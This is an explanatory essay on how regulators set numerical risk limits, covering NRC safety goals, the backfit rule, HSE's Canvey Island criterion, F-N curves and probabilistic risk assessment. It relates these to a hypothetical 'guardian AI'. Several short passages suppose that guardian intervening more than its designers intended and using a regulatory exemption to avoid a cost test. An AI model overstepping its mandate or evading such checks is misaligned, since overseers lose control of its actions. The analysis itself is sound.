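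The Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade body, also proposed a limit, capping individual risk at 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, which he considered typical of the risks people accept in everyday life. Both proposals compared reactors with ordinary causes of death, but Starr's limit was about ten times as high.

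### Two goals and two objectives

The NRC published a draft policy in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983, and settled on a final one in August 1986. The final policy sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear power should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals. The second is that its risk to society as a whole should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

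Each goal depends on what counts as "significant", so the NRC added two quantitative health objectives, which cap the added risk of death near a plant at 0.1 percent of the comparable background risk. Each year, Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, which gives the following figures.

| Kind of death | Whose risk | Background risk a year | 0.1 percent of it |
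|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident | Average person within 1 mile | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer death from the plant's operation | Population within 10 miles | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

The 0.1 percent is a judgement. The NRC reasoned that a share this small would give people who live or work near a plant no special cause for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters preferred 1 percent, which would have made both figures ten times higher.

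The limit depends as much on the background risk chosen for comparison as on the percentage. If the NRC had applied its 0.1 percent to HSE's background figure of 1 in 100 a year for all causes of death, the limit would have been 1 in 100,000 a year, twenty times its figure for prompt deaths. Someone who lives within a mile of an American plant that just meets both of the NRC's actual objectives has an added risk of about 2.5 in a million a year. That is close to the 1 in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, although the two regulators reached their figures in different ways.

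How strict an objective is also depends on whose risk is averaged. The 1982 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of the plant. The final version uses 10 miles, which makes the same percentage harder to meet because it excludes people farther away, whose small doses would lower the average. The advisory committee had originally wanted limits for the most exposed individuals, who may face a higher risk than the average person within a mile.

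In 1985 the committee pointed out a larger gap, which is that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people live near the plant. It looks like a measure of societal risk only because it refers to a population. At a risk of 2 in a million a year, a plant with 50,000 people within 10 miles would cause an average of one cancer death every ten years. With a million people nearby, it would cause two every year and still meet the objective. The NRC's goal for society therefore has no figure that depends on the number of victims.

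The 1983 trial policy also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. The NRC promised to do everything necessary to keep them very low, but a risk target is supposed to replace such open-ended promises. This exclusion would be a serious problem for a guardian AI, because several of the catastrophes it exists to prevent, such as an engineered disease, could be caused deliberately.

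### From a death rate to a damaged core

Engineers cannot easily design a pump to meet a cancer rate, because estimating deaths around a plant requires modelling the weather, the local population and the evacuation as well as the reactor. The advisory committee concluded in 1996 that relying only on the health objectives was impractical for routine decisions about individual plants. The NRC's staff instead use two frequencies that depend mainly on the plant.

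- Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- A large early release should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. This is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate, so that some of them might die promptly.

In a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met these targets, core damage would happen about once a century and a large early release about once every thousand years. The actual accident record may differ from these predictions.

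The ratio between the targets reflects the job of the containment, the strong building around a reactor that is meant to hold in whatever escapes from the core. If it fails early in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents, a plant that meets the first target also meets the second:

1 in 10,000 × 1 in 10 = 1 in 100,000

Separate targets also stop a designer from relying entirely on a well-protected core and building a weak containment, or the reverse.

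The connection with the health objectives needs another probability, the chance that a person dies if the accident happens. For prompt deaths,

yearly risk of prompt death = frequency of large early release × chance of death given such a release

If the release frequency is 1 in 100,000, the risk stays within 5 in 10 million as long as the average person within a mile has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of dying in a release. By the same reasoning, if core damage happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, the average person within 10 miles must have no more than a 1 in 50 chance of a resulting fatal cancer.

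The NRC's staff chose 1 in 100,000 for large early releases because existing risk assessments indicated that this would satisfy the prompt-death objective without being much stricter than necessary. The figure therefore depends on those assessments' assumptions about the containment, the wind, the number of people nearby and how quickly they could leave. A severe earthquake could undermine several of these assumptions at once by damaging the core, cracking the containment and blocking the roads. The assessments were also of light-water reactors, the type American utilities operate. Under guidance the NRC endorsed in 2020, designers of other reactor types add up the risk from every accident they analyse and compare the total with the health objectives themselves.

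An earlier attempt at this translation failed. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. The staff suggested defining it as a release that could kill at least one person outside the site. In 1990 the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, believed this target was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. Three years later, the staff found that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives, and the Commission let them abandon the work.

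Suppose, for example, that a release just large enough to kill somebody gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. At one release in a million reactor-years, that person's risk is 1 in a billion a year, which is 500 times lower than the prompt-death objective. Engineers working to the release target would have been following a much stricter policy than the one the Commission had chosen. The advisory committee had warned of this danger, and one of its rules was that a lower-level target must not be so conservative that it amounts to a new policy.

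Designers of a guardian AI would face the same problem if they turned a limit on catastrophe into targets for things the system can monitor, such as the number of laboratories with dangerous equipment. For each target, they would need to estimate how often the monitored condition leads to catastrophe. If that estimate were too pessimistic, the guardian would intervene far more than the people who set θ intended.

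### The goals and the legal minimum

A plant's licence depends on adequate protection rather than on the safety goals, which are not legal limits. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, but can demand more than they require if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard. Cost is not supposed to determine what counts as adequate protection. A plant can therefore keep its licence without meeting the safety goals, and even meeting them easily does not excuse it from any regulation.

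The NRC's staff and its advisory committee disagreed about what the goals were for. The committee thought they should be used to test the regulations. If plants that followed the regulations did not, as a class, meet the goals, the regulations would be inadequate. As the committee understood it, the staff saw the goals as something to aim for but not necessarily reach. In 1990 the Commission decided to use the goals to judge regulations in general, not individual licences. It also declined to define adequate protection in general terms or tie it formally to the goals. According to a 1998 NRC staff paper, the same decision made the goals the agency's definition of "how safe is safe enough".

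The Commission kept the goals out of licensing mainly because it thought the risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as standards, although a sample of risk assessments suggested that plants were doing better than the health objectives. The policy calls for mean estimates, which average over the range of possible values, and an account of what analysts do not know. It does not include the core damage target. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, asked the Commission to approve a revised text that would have added the target, but the Commission refused. As of the NRC's 2025 history, the policy had not changed since 1986.

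### How the backfit rule restrains the regulator

The goals have their most practical effect when the NRC wants to change a plant it has already approved, which it calls a backfit. Under the backfit rule, the NRC must find that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The rule exempts changes that a plant needs for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements.

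The Commission has never put a number on "substantial". Its staff use the safety goals as a screen, comparing a proposal's effect on core damage frequency with the target of 1 in 10,000. A reduction of at least that size is clearly substantial. For smaller reductions, the staff also look at how likely the containment is to fail early. Depending on the result, they either go on to a full cost-benefit analysis or refer the decision to a manager. They normally drop proposals that offer only the smallest improvements.

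The screen measures how much risk a change would remove, so it becomes harder to pass as a plant gets safer. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 5,000 could achieve the clearly substantial reduction by halving that frequency. A reactor at 1 in 20,000 could not achieve it even by eliminating core damage. The NRC can still order a smaller improvement there, but it needs a stronger argument.

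A proposal that passes the screen must then justify its cost. The 1983 trial policy valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is one rem of radiation (10 mSv) to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The Atomic Industrial Forum had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, so by the same conversion the NRC's figure came to about $10 million per life.

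Suppose that a new valve would reduce the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000, that the accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, and that the plant has 30 years left to run. The expected saving is

2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 30 = 600 person-rem

or $600,000 at the 1983 value. Under the NRC's guidelines, benefits need only equal or exceed costs, so it could justify a valve that cost up to that amount. Under ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10, a British operator might have to spend $6 million for the same benefit. The American regulator would also have to get the valve past the screen first, because the reduction is only a tenth of what is clearly substantial.

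For a time the NRC had an even firmer stopping rule. Under the 1983 version of its policy, staff were to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. This reversed the 1982 draft, which would have required cost-benefit comparisons even when risks were below the numerical targets, much as ALARP does. The final policy contained no cost-benefit guideline and partly left the matter to later guidance. The advisory committee had worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions rather than one of several.

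The Commission also resisted the kind of ratchet that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes in Britain. Around 1990, American companies were designing new reactors to have core damage less than once in 100,000 years, ten times better than the Commission's benchmark. The Commission applauded them, and better designs became normal, but it said it would not base new requirements on the industry's design objectives.

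A comparable rule for a guardian AI would make it prove that each new intervention removed a substantial amount of risk and was worth what people would lose. The guardian would have to forgo some cheap precautions, including the £100 measure that British law would require at a risk of 1 in 10 million. This comes closer than ALARP to limiting what the guardian does. But the backfit rule exempts measures needed for adequate protection, and the regulator itself applies that exemption. A guardian that could decide which interventions counted as the necessary minimum could use the same exemption to avoid the test.

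### What the health objectives leave out

Both health objectives count only deaths from radiation. A reactor accident can also contaminate farmland, force people to leave their homes and close businesses for years. When the NRC wrote the policy, it cited evacuation and contaminated property among the reasons for preventing severe core damage, but it set no target for either. A staff group had recommended leaving out the non-economic loss of things such as water bodies, farmland and burial grounds because it was hard to quantify.

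The 1986 Chernobyl accident made this omission harder to defend. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that land contamination could have a major effect on society. In 2000 they considered a numerical goal for it but decided that their models of distant contamination were too weak. They proposed a statement in words instead, but the Commission rejected it in 2001 along with the rest of the revised policy.

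The 2011 Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths from radiation, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and some of the older evacuees died from the strain of the move. The prompt-death objective does not count these harms, so an evacuation that gets everyone out in time satisfies it completely. The target for large early releases has the same gap, because a release that begins after people have left does not count as early, however much land it contaminates.

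In 2012 the NRC's staff gave the Commission three options: change nothing, update the guidance on estimating economic losses, or explore a wider change that could include a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The advisory committee favoured exploring the wider change, although three of its members preferred updating the guidance to keep regulation stable. In March 2013 the Commission chose to update the guidance. It held that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety. Property damage can therefore make a backfit more worthwhile, but reactors have no target for limiting land contamination.

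Several other countries have targets that do reflect lost land. They limit releases of caesium-137, a radioactive substance that stays in soil for decades.

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | Over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137: 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Canada, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | Over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137: 1 in 1,000,000 |
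| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | Over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137: 1 in 2,000,000 |

In 2013 Japan's regulator agreed a caesium release figure of 100 terabecquerels, roughly a hundredth of what escaped at Fukushima. Canada uses the same amount for releases that might force people to move away for a long time, and has a separate target for releases that might require a temporary evacuation. These targets count displacement as a harm even when everybody survives. The release figures are not directly comparable with the American one, which concerns timing and prompt deaths, but the stricter core damage targets for new plants are comparable with their American counterpart.

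The choice of which harms to count would matter even more for a guardian AI, because its interventions could cause the losses that the American objectives omit. If θ covered only deaths, moving a city's population away from a suspected danger would register only as a benefit. A target like Canada's would at least count the loss of people's homes, although it would not specify how much risk justified that loss.

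### What has changed since 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order allowed nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones. The order also requires the agency to consider nuclear power's contribution to economic and national security, in addition to safety, health and the environment. None of the rules the NRC had listed by March 2026 mentioned the safety goals in its title. The changes so far affect how the NRC uses the goals and the calculations behind them, but the 0.1 percent objectives remain in place.

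The broadest proposal came on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes its 17 reforms. One would let operators change a plant without the NRC's prior approval if they used core damage and large early release frequencies to show that the change would increase accident risk no more than minimally. The NRC already uses these frequencies when it reviews some proposed changes, and it expects operators of plants above either target to propose only changes that do not increase risk. Under the new proposal, an operator's own risk assessment could determine whether the NRC reviewed a change in advance.

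The proposal would also stop the NRC from ordering changes to a certified design during construction merely to make reactors more alike. It would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", with thresholds based on data. That could remove precautions against accidents that are hardly possible, but it would also make decisions depend more on estimates of how rare an accident is, and there may be little data to support those estimates. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, after the order's deadline of 23 November.

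On the same day, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with explicit numerical limits, caps on doses over several years and reporting thresholds. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the executive order also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. The results of the cancer objective depend heavily on that model. If analysts assumed that low doses were harmless, they would calculate fewer deaths after an accident, and a reactor could meet the objective by a wider margin without any change to its equipment.

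The NRC's new Part 53 rules give advanced reactors an optional licensing route that explicitly uses risk assessment. The NRC has also finished a narrower reform that lets applicants support a commercial licence with analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the energy and war departments (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). The NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

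The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which first proposed the safety goals, is losing some of its work. In March 2026 the NRC listed a planned rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The rule it announced in November was worded more mildly. It keeps the committee but concentrates its reviews on new kinds of reactor and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, had warned in July that the wider reforms must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight. More decisions would depend on calculated accident frequencies, and fewer applications would be reviewed by the outside experts who have pressed the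 NRC on the limits of such calculations since 1979.

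## How are limits set for accidents that kill many people at once?

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people die together. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant. If the plant explodes once every 100,000 years on average and the explosion kills all of them, each resident's risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year. The risk is the same if the plant instead has small accidents that kill one resident every 100 years on average. Under HSE's limit for the public, the two cases count as equally risky, even though the explosion causes as many deaths in one day as the small accidents cause in 100,000 years.

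HSE met this problem when it advised councils on new buildings near hazardous sites. A supermarket near a chemical works adds very little to any one shopper's risk, but an accident at a busy time would be a disaster. HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 people at peak times as equivalent to ten houses. That conversion is enough for a planning decision, but a general limit on large accidents needs a measure of societal risk.

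### Drawing an F-N curve

The usual measure is the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. A hypothetical plant with four possible accidents shows how analysts draw one.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency a year | F: accidents with N or more deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop fire | 1 | 0.005 (1 in 200) | 0.00561 |
| Tank fire | 10 | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.00061 |
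| Toxic gas leak | 50 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.00011 |
| Gas cloud explosion | 500 | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 0.00001 |

The last column adds up frequencies from the bottom. An accident with 10 or more deaths could be the tank fire, the leak or the explosion, so F(10) is 0.0005 + 0.0001 + 0.00001. Analysts plot these values on scales where each step is a factor of ten, which gives a staircase that descends to the right.

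Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency gives 0.005 expected deaths a year for each of the four accidents, which adds up to an average of one death every 50 years for the whole plant. That average would be the same if workshop fires caused all the deaths, but the curve shows that a quarter of the expected deaths come from an explosion that would kill 500 people at once.

### The limit line

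A regulator can set a limit by drawing a line on the same graph and requiring the whole curve to stay on or below it:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵅ for every N

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill anybody, and α (alpha) determines how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A plant with only one possible accident is then allowed the same number of expected deaths a year whether the accident kills one person or 1,000. Engineers call this risk-neutral. If α is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. Each death in a 100-death accident then counts as much as 100 separate deaths, which engineers call aversion to large accidents.

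The choice of α can determine whether the invented plant passes. Suppose both lines go through the point for 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. C is then 0.01 for the first line and 0.5 for the second.

| Deaths (N) | The plant's F | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00561 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00061 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.00011 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |

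The plant passes the first test everywhere but fails the second because the explosion is five times as frequent as that test allows. The steeper line also allows small accidents to happen more often.

Limit lines come from nuclear engineering. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed one for reactors that set a maximum frequency for each size of radioactive release. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, assumed that a reactor could be made to conform to Farmer's line, calculated the highest risk to any member of the public, and suggested that this risk would be negligible. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, describe such lines as a way to mark risks as unacceptable when their expected harm exceeds a preset limit. An F-N line applies Farmer's idea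 to the number of deaths instead of the size of a release, so it can also be used for chemical plants.

### Canvey Island

The point at 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 is HSE's own criterion, which HSE traces to Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. In 1978 about 33,000 people lived there, next to what their MP, Sir Bernard Braine, called the largest concentration of gas, chemical and oil storage in the country. Two companies also had permission to build oil refineries on the island. The two roads off the island met at a single roundabout.

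According to his own account in Hansard (1978), Braine held up the business of the House of Commons in July 1974 with the longest backbench speech for over a century. The government then held an inquiry into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission, and the inspector recommended revoking it. One of his assessors suggested studying all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one site would set off another elsewhere.

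The Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate carried out the study for HSE between 1976 and 1978. Albert Booth, the employment secretary, told Parliament that it was the first of its kind in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). The team visited each installation, worked out what could go wrong, and estimated how likely each accident was and how many casualties it would cause. HSE had asked them to err on the side of pessimism.

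They found that leaking gas could form a cloud and drift towards houses before catching fire, that spilled ammonia could kill people in some weather, and that splinters from one exploding tank could pierce others. None of the companies had systematically examined the few accidents that might harm people outside their fences. British Gas's methane terminal accounted for about a third of the total risk from existing sites.

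The team proposed building higher containment walls around oil tanks, installing water sprays to dilute escaping hydrogen fluoride, emptying a pipeline that carried liquefied petroleum gas, and strictly enforcing an 8-knot speed limit for ships. It estimated that these changes together would cut the risk by half, and perhaps by three quarters. HSE concluded that with these changes the existing plants could keep running and the refineries could go ahead.

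About a thousand local people met the team that wrote the report at a public meeting and, by Braine's account, left unconvinced. He called it a "lunatic conclusion" to tell people that their danger could be halved and then add two new hazards. He also objected to averaging the risk over an area nine miles long, saying that families beside the methane terminal were probably in ten times as much danger. A minister, Guy Barnett, replied that the team had assessed five specific places on the island, all fairly close to the installations.

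In February 1980 an electrical engineer who had worked at the terminal told HSE that its safety systems were defective. Inspectors found that the overfill alarms were out of order on five of the six above-ground tanks. An overfilled tank could rupture and release the kind of gas cloud the study had described. HSE served three enforcement notices on British Gas that April (Hansard (1980)), and an inspector confirmed in May 1981 that the company had complied with the last of them (Hansard (1981)). Patrick Mayhew, an employment minister, told MPs that HSE's duty was to judge when enough had been done, not to ensure that "no possible risk exists". HSE advised that these measures would be enough.

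The inspector at the reopened refinery inquiry broadly accepted HSE's estimates and thought the refinery would add comparatively little risk, but he disagreed with HSE about whether the methane terminal should stay. He judged it wrong to leave the terminal so close to people's homes unless someone could install a foolproof device to protect them. In March 1981 the environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, ordered a full inquiry into the terminal (Hansard (1981)).

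### From one island to a national criterion

According to HSE, Parliament discussed the Canvey reports and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be "just tolerable". That judgement became the reference point for later limits. In 2001, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

An earlier limit based on Canvey was ten times more lenient than the 2001 criterion. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which studied the transport of hazardous goods, used HSE's second Canvey assessment to set a limit of 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, with α equal to 1. That line allowed an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 500 years. The limits may differ partly because the committee's applied to all the risk a local community faced, while the 2001 criterion applies to a single industrial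 activity, such as all of one company's units on a site.

The committee had more trouble finding a limit for the whole country. It multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous substances at Canvey by the tonnage handled in Britain and called the result a "national scrutiny level". It could not decide whether this or any other level was the point at which the national risk became intolerable. A guardian AI responsible for the whole world would face the same difficulty, and scaling by tonnage would let the permitted risk grow with the amount of dangerous activity.

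HSE's criterion is not law, but industry has widely accepted it, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). HSE guidance from 2012 extends the 50-death point along a line with α equal to 1 and sets the broadly acceptable boundary 100 times lower. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported HSE estimates that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 or so major hazard sites exceeded the 50-death criterion.

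HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An engineered disease is even less like a chemical plant than those accidents are, and whether the line can be extended to all humanity is a separate question. The ministers were also judging plants that supplied gas, fuel and jobs, while an engineered disease offers no such benefits.

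### The Dutch line

The Netherlands adopted a steeper line. For hazardous sites, its guideline is F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N² for accidents with 10 or more deaths.

| Deaths (N) | British upper limit | British broadly acceptable boundary | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

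At 10 deaths, the Dutch line is the same as Britain's broadly acceptable boundary. At 1,000 deaths it is 100 times stricter than that boundary and 10,000 times stricter than the British upper limit.

The Dutch government introduced its societal-risk line as a limit in the late 1980s but later downgraded it to an "orientation value". A 2004 decree set a legally binding limit on individual risk of 1 in a million a year for homes near hazardous sites, but let local authorities exceed the societal line if they justified their decision. The Dutch therefore combined a very strict societal figure with a duty to justify exceeding it, while HSE chose a much more lenient figure and relied on ALARP to push risks below it.

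### Should large accidents count for more?

The argument for a steeper line is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. HSE listed the cost of the emergency, the loss of plant and land, and the shock to social and political life, as well as any extra aversion people feel to many deaths at once. Chernobyl disrupted the surrounding area, cut electricity production and frightened people in other countries.

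A literature review for HSE, summarised by O'Donnell, found little evidence that people object to the number of deaths itself. People do react more strongly to accidents of a kind they dread, accidents they can blame on a company or government, and accidents that suggest more are coming. A small accident can have all of these features. A second report for HSE found some support for considering scale in the final decision, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the calculated risk.

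A steep slope is also a crude way to represent the indirect harm. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs per death and calculates the loss each slope implies. With α equal to 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs, nearly all of it for harm beyond the deaths. With α equal to 3, the loss is 7,000 trillion francs, over 70 times the yearly output of the world economy. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents separately.

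Giving extra weight to large accidents can also reward people for dividing a project into smaller ones, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". If an accident's harm is scored as the square of the number of deaths, one development where 100 people might die scores 10,000. Ten developments where 10 people might die in each score 100 apiece, for a total of 1,000. But dividing the project makes nobody safer if one explosion could hit all ten developments.

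### The incoherence objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects to limit lines of any slope because the test uses only the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line, or goes furthest above it. Dividing F(N) by the limit at that point gives the system's score, and a score of 1 means the system is just tolerable.

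Two plants with the same score can therefore have very different death tolls. Take the line F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N, which passes through HSE's 50-death point. A plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years just touches the line and causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A second plant might touch it at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000. Expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over all N, so its total is

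0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

Høj points out that the two are equally acceptable by this test although the second is 7.5 times as deadly.

Evans and Verlander's more serious criticism is that the judgements contradict one another. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates this with a very lenient line, F(N) ≤ 1/N. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each is exactly at its limit, which gives it a score of 1. If the two are assessed together against the sum of their limits, 2/N, the frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 per year and the limit is 0.2. The combined score is 0.55, so two systems with no margin separately appear to have plenty together. Against a single 1/N limit, the combined system would score 1.1 and fail.

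The same flaw can reverse a choice between two options. Suppose option X kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.09 a year and option Y kills 100 people with a frequency of 0.01 a year. On the 1/N line, X scores 0.9 and Y scores 1, so X looks better. If an unrelated hazard also kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.05 a year under either option, X scores 1.4 and Y still scores 1, so Y looks better. A guardian AI that ranked interventions by these scores could reverse its ranking because of a hazard that none of them affected.

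Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. Expected harms can be added, so an unrelated hazard raises the totals for X and Y equally and leaves their order unchanged. But somebody must still decide how much worse one accident with 100 deaths is than 100 accidents with one death each. Høj shows that the slope of a limit line corresponds to an exponent in the measure of harm, so the dispute about α becomes a dispute about that exponent.

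Defenders of F-N curves can reply that a single average does not show whether the deaths come from frequent small accidents or rare disasters. O'Donnell's comparison of measures lists "no significant disadvantages" for the curves apart from concern about Evans and Verlander's point, which I. L. Hirst had considered in a 1998 paper. HSE accepts that the method has drawbacks but found it helpful "in the absence of much else".

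The importance of the objection depends on how the line is used. HSE uses it to identify intolerable risks and uses ALARP to choose between precautions. ALARP's standard calculation adds up expected deaths, much as Evans and Verlander recommend, so inconsistent rankings do less damage. But the limit itself still depends on whether an assessor treats neighbouring plants as one system or two. A cap on expected harm would avoid that problem if the caps for separate systems were added together, though a guardian's designers would still have to choose the cap.

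## Can anyone show that a very small risk target has been met?

Every limit in the British, Dutch and American schemes is compared with an estimate of the risk. To apply HSE's 50-death criterion, somebody must judge whether an explosion that has never happened at a site would happen there more than once in 5,000 years. No site has records that long, so engineers have to calculate the frequency. The quality of the calculation would matter even more for a guardian AI that used θ as its stopping point, because it would stop when its estimate of the risk fell below θ, whatever the true risk was.

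### Building an estimate from an event tree

Because accidents are scarce, probabilistic risk assessment divides a rare disaster into more common steps. An event tree starts with one mishap and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. The tree below extends the chain in which a plant loses outside power (0.05 times a year), its generators fail (1 time in 1,000) and its operators fail to restore cooling (1 time in 10). It adds the containment, which fails early in 1 in 10 of the resulting accidents.

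| Generators | Operators | Containment | Result | Frequency a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | No damage | 0.04995 |
| Fail | Restore cooling | | No core damage | 0.000045 |
| Fail | Do not restore cooling | Holds | Core damage | 0.0000045 |
| Fail | Do not restore cooling | Fails early | Core damage and large early release | 0.0000005 |

Analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch. The last two rows add up to core damage once in 200,000 years.

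The figure for the generators comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 2,500, or 0.0004. But contaminated fuel could stop both at once, and if that happens 6 times in 10,000, the chance of losing both is 0.0004 + 0.0006 = 0.001. The method works because engineers can measure a failure rate of 1 in 50 with a few hundred test starts.

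Its weak point is the multiplication, which gives the wrong answer if one cause can disable several safeguards. Suppose the tree leaves out a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years, cutting the outside power and disabling both generators, and that the operators then fail to restore cooling half the time. The flood alone damages the core once in 2,000 years, 100 times as often as the whole tree predicts. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators.

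### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study introduced the method to American regulation in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed two plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. In their public summary, they wrote that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would.

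The NRC later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely, but it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It said the margins of error were "greatly understated". Cautious assumptions had raised some estimates, while leaving out some causes and shared failures had lowered others. Nobody had a good way to predict what operators would do in an emergency. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

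The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. American plants had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate the chance that a core would already have melted was about 1 in 40. A single accident is weak evidence that the rate was wrong.

The study had done better at identifying the kind of accident to expect. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

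### How many accidents have there been?

The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The American target rate of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years would have produced about two accidents in that time. Whether the actual number is higher depends on how one counts them.

| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
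|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 32 percent |
| Reactors: as above, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 percent |
| Reactors, including partial melting at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.1 percent |

The second rule fits the target best, because core damage frequency is a rate for each reactor and all five cores suffered severe damage. But the last column assumes that accidents happen independently, and the three at Fukushima had the same cause. For a statistical test, it is therefore fairer to count Fukushima once. That gives a total of three accidents, which is not surprising at the target rate.

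Defenders of the industry's record also object to including Chernobyl, whose Soviet design Western regulators would not have licensed, and the early reactors in the last row. Critics answer that those plants were considered safe enough when they opened. The United States, which set this target, has had one such accident in over 4,000 reactor-years, or two if Fermi 1 is included. Even if every American reactor had exactly met the target, the chance of at least one such accident would have been about one in three.

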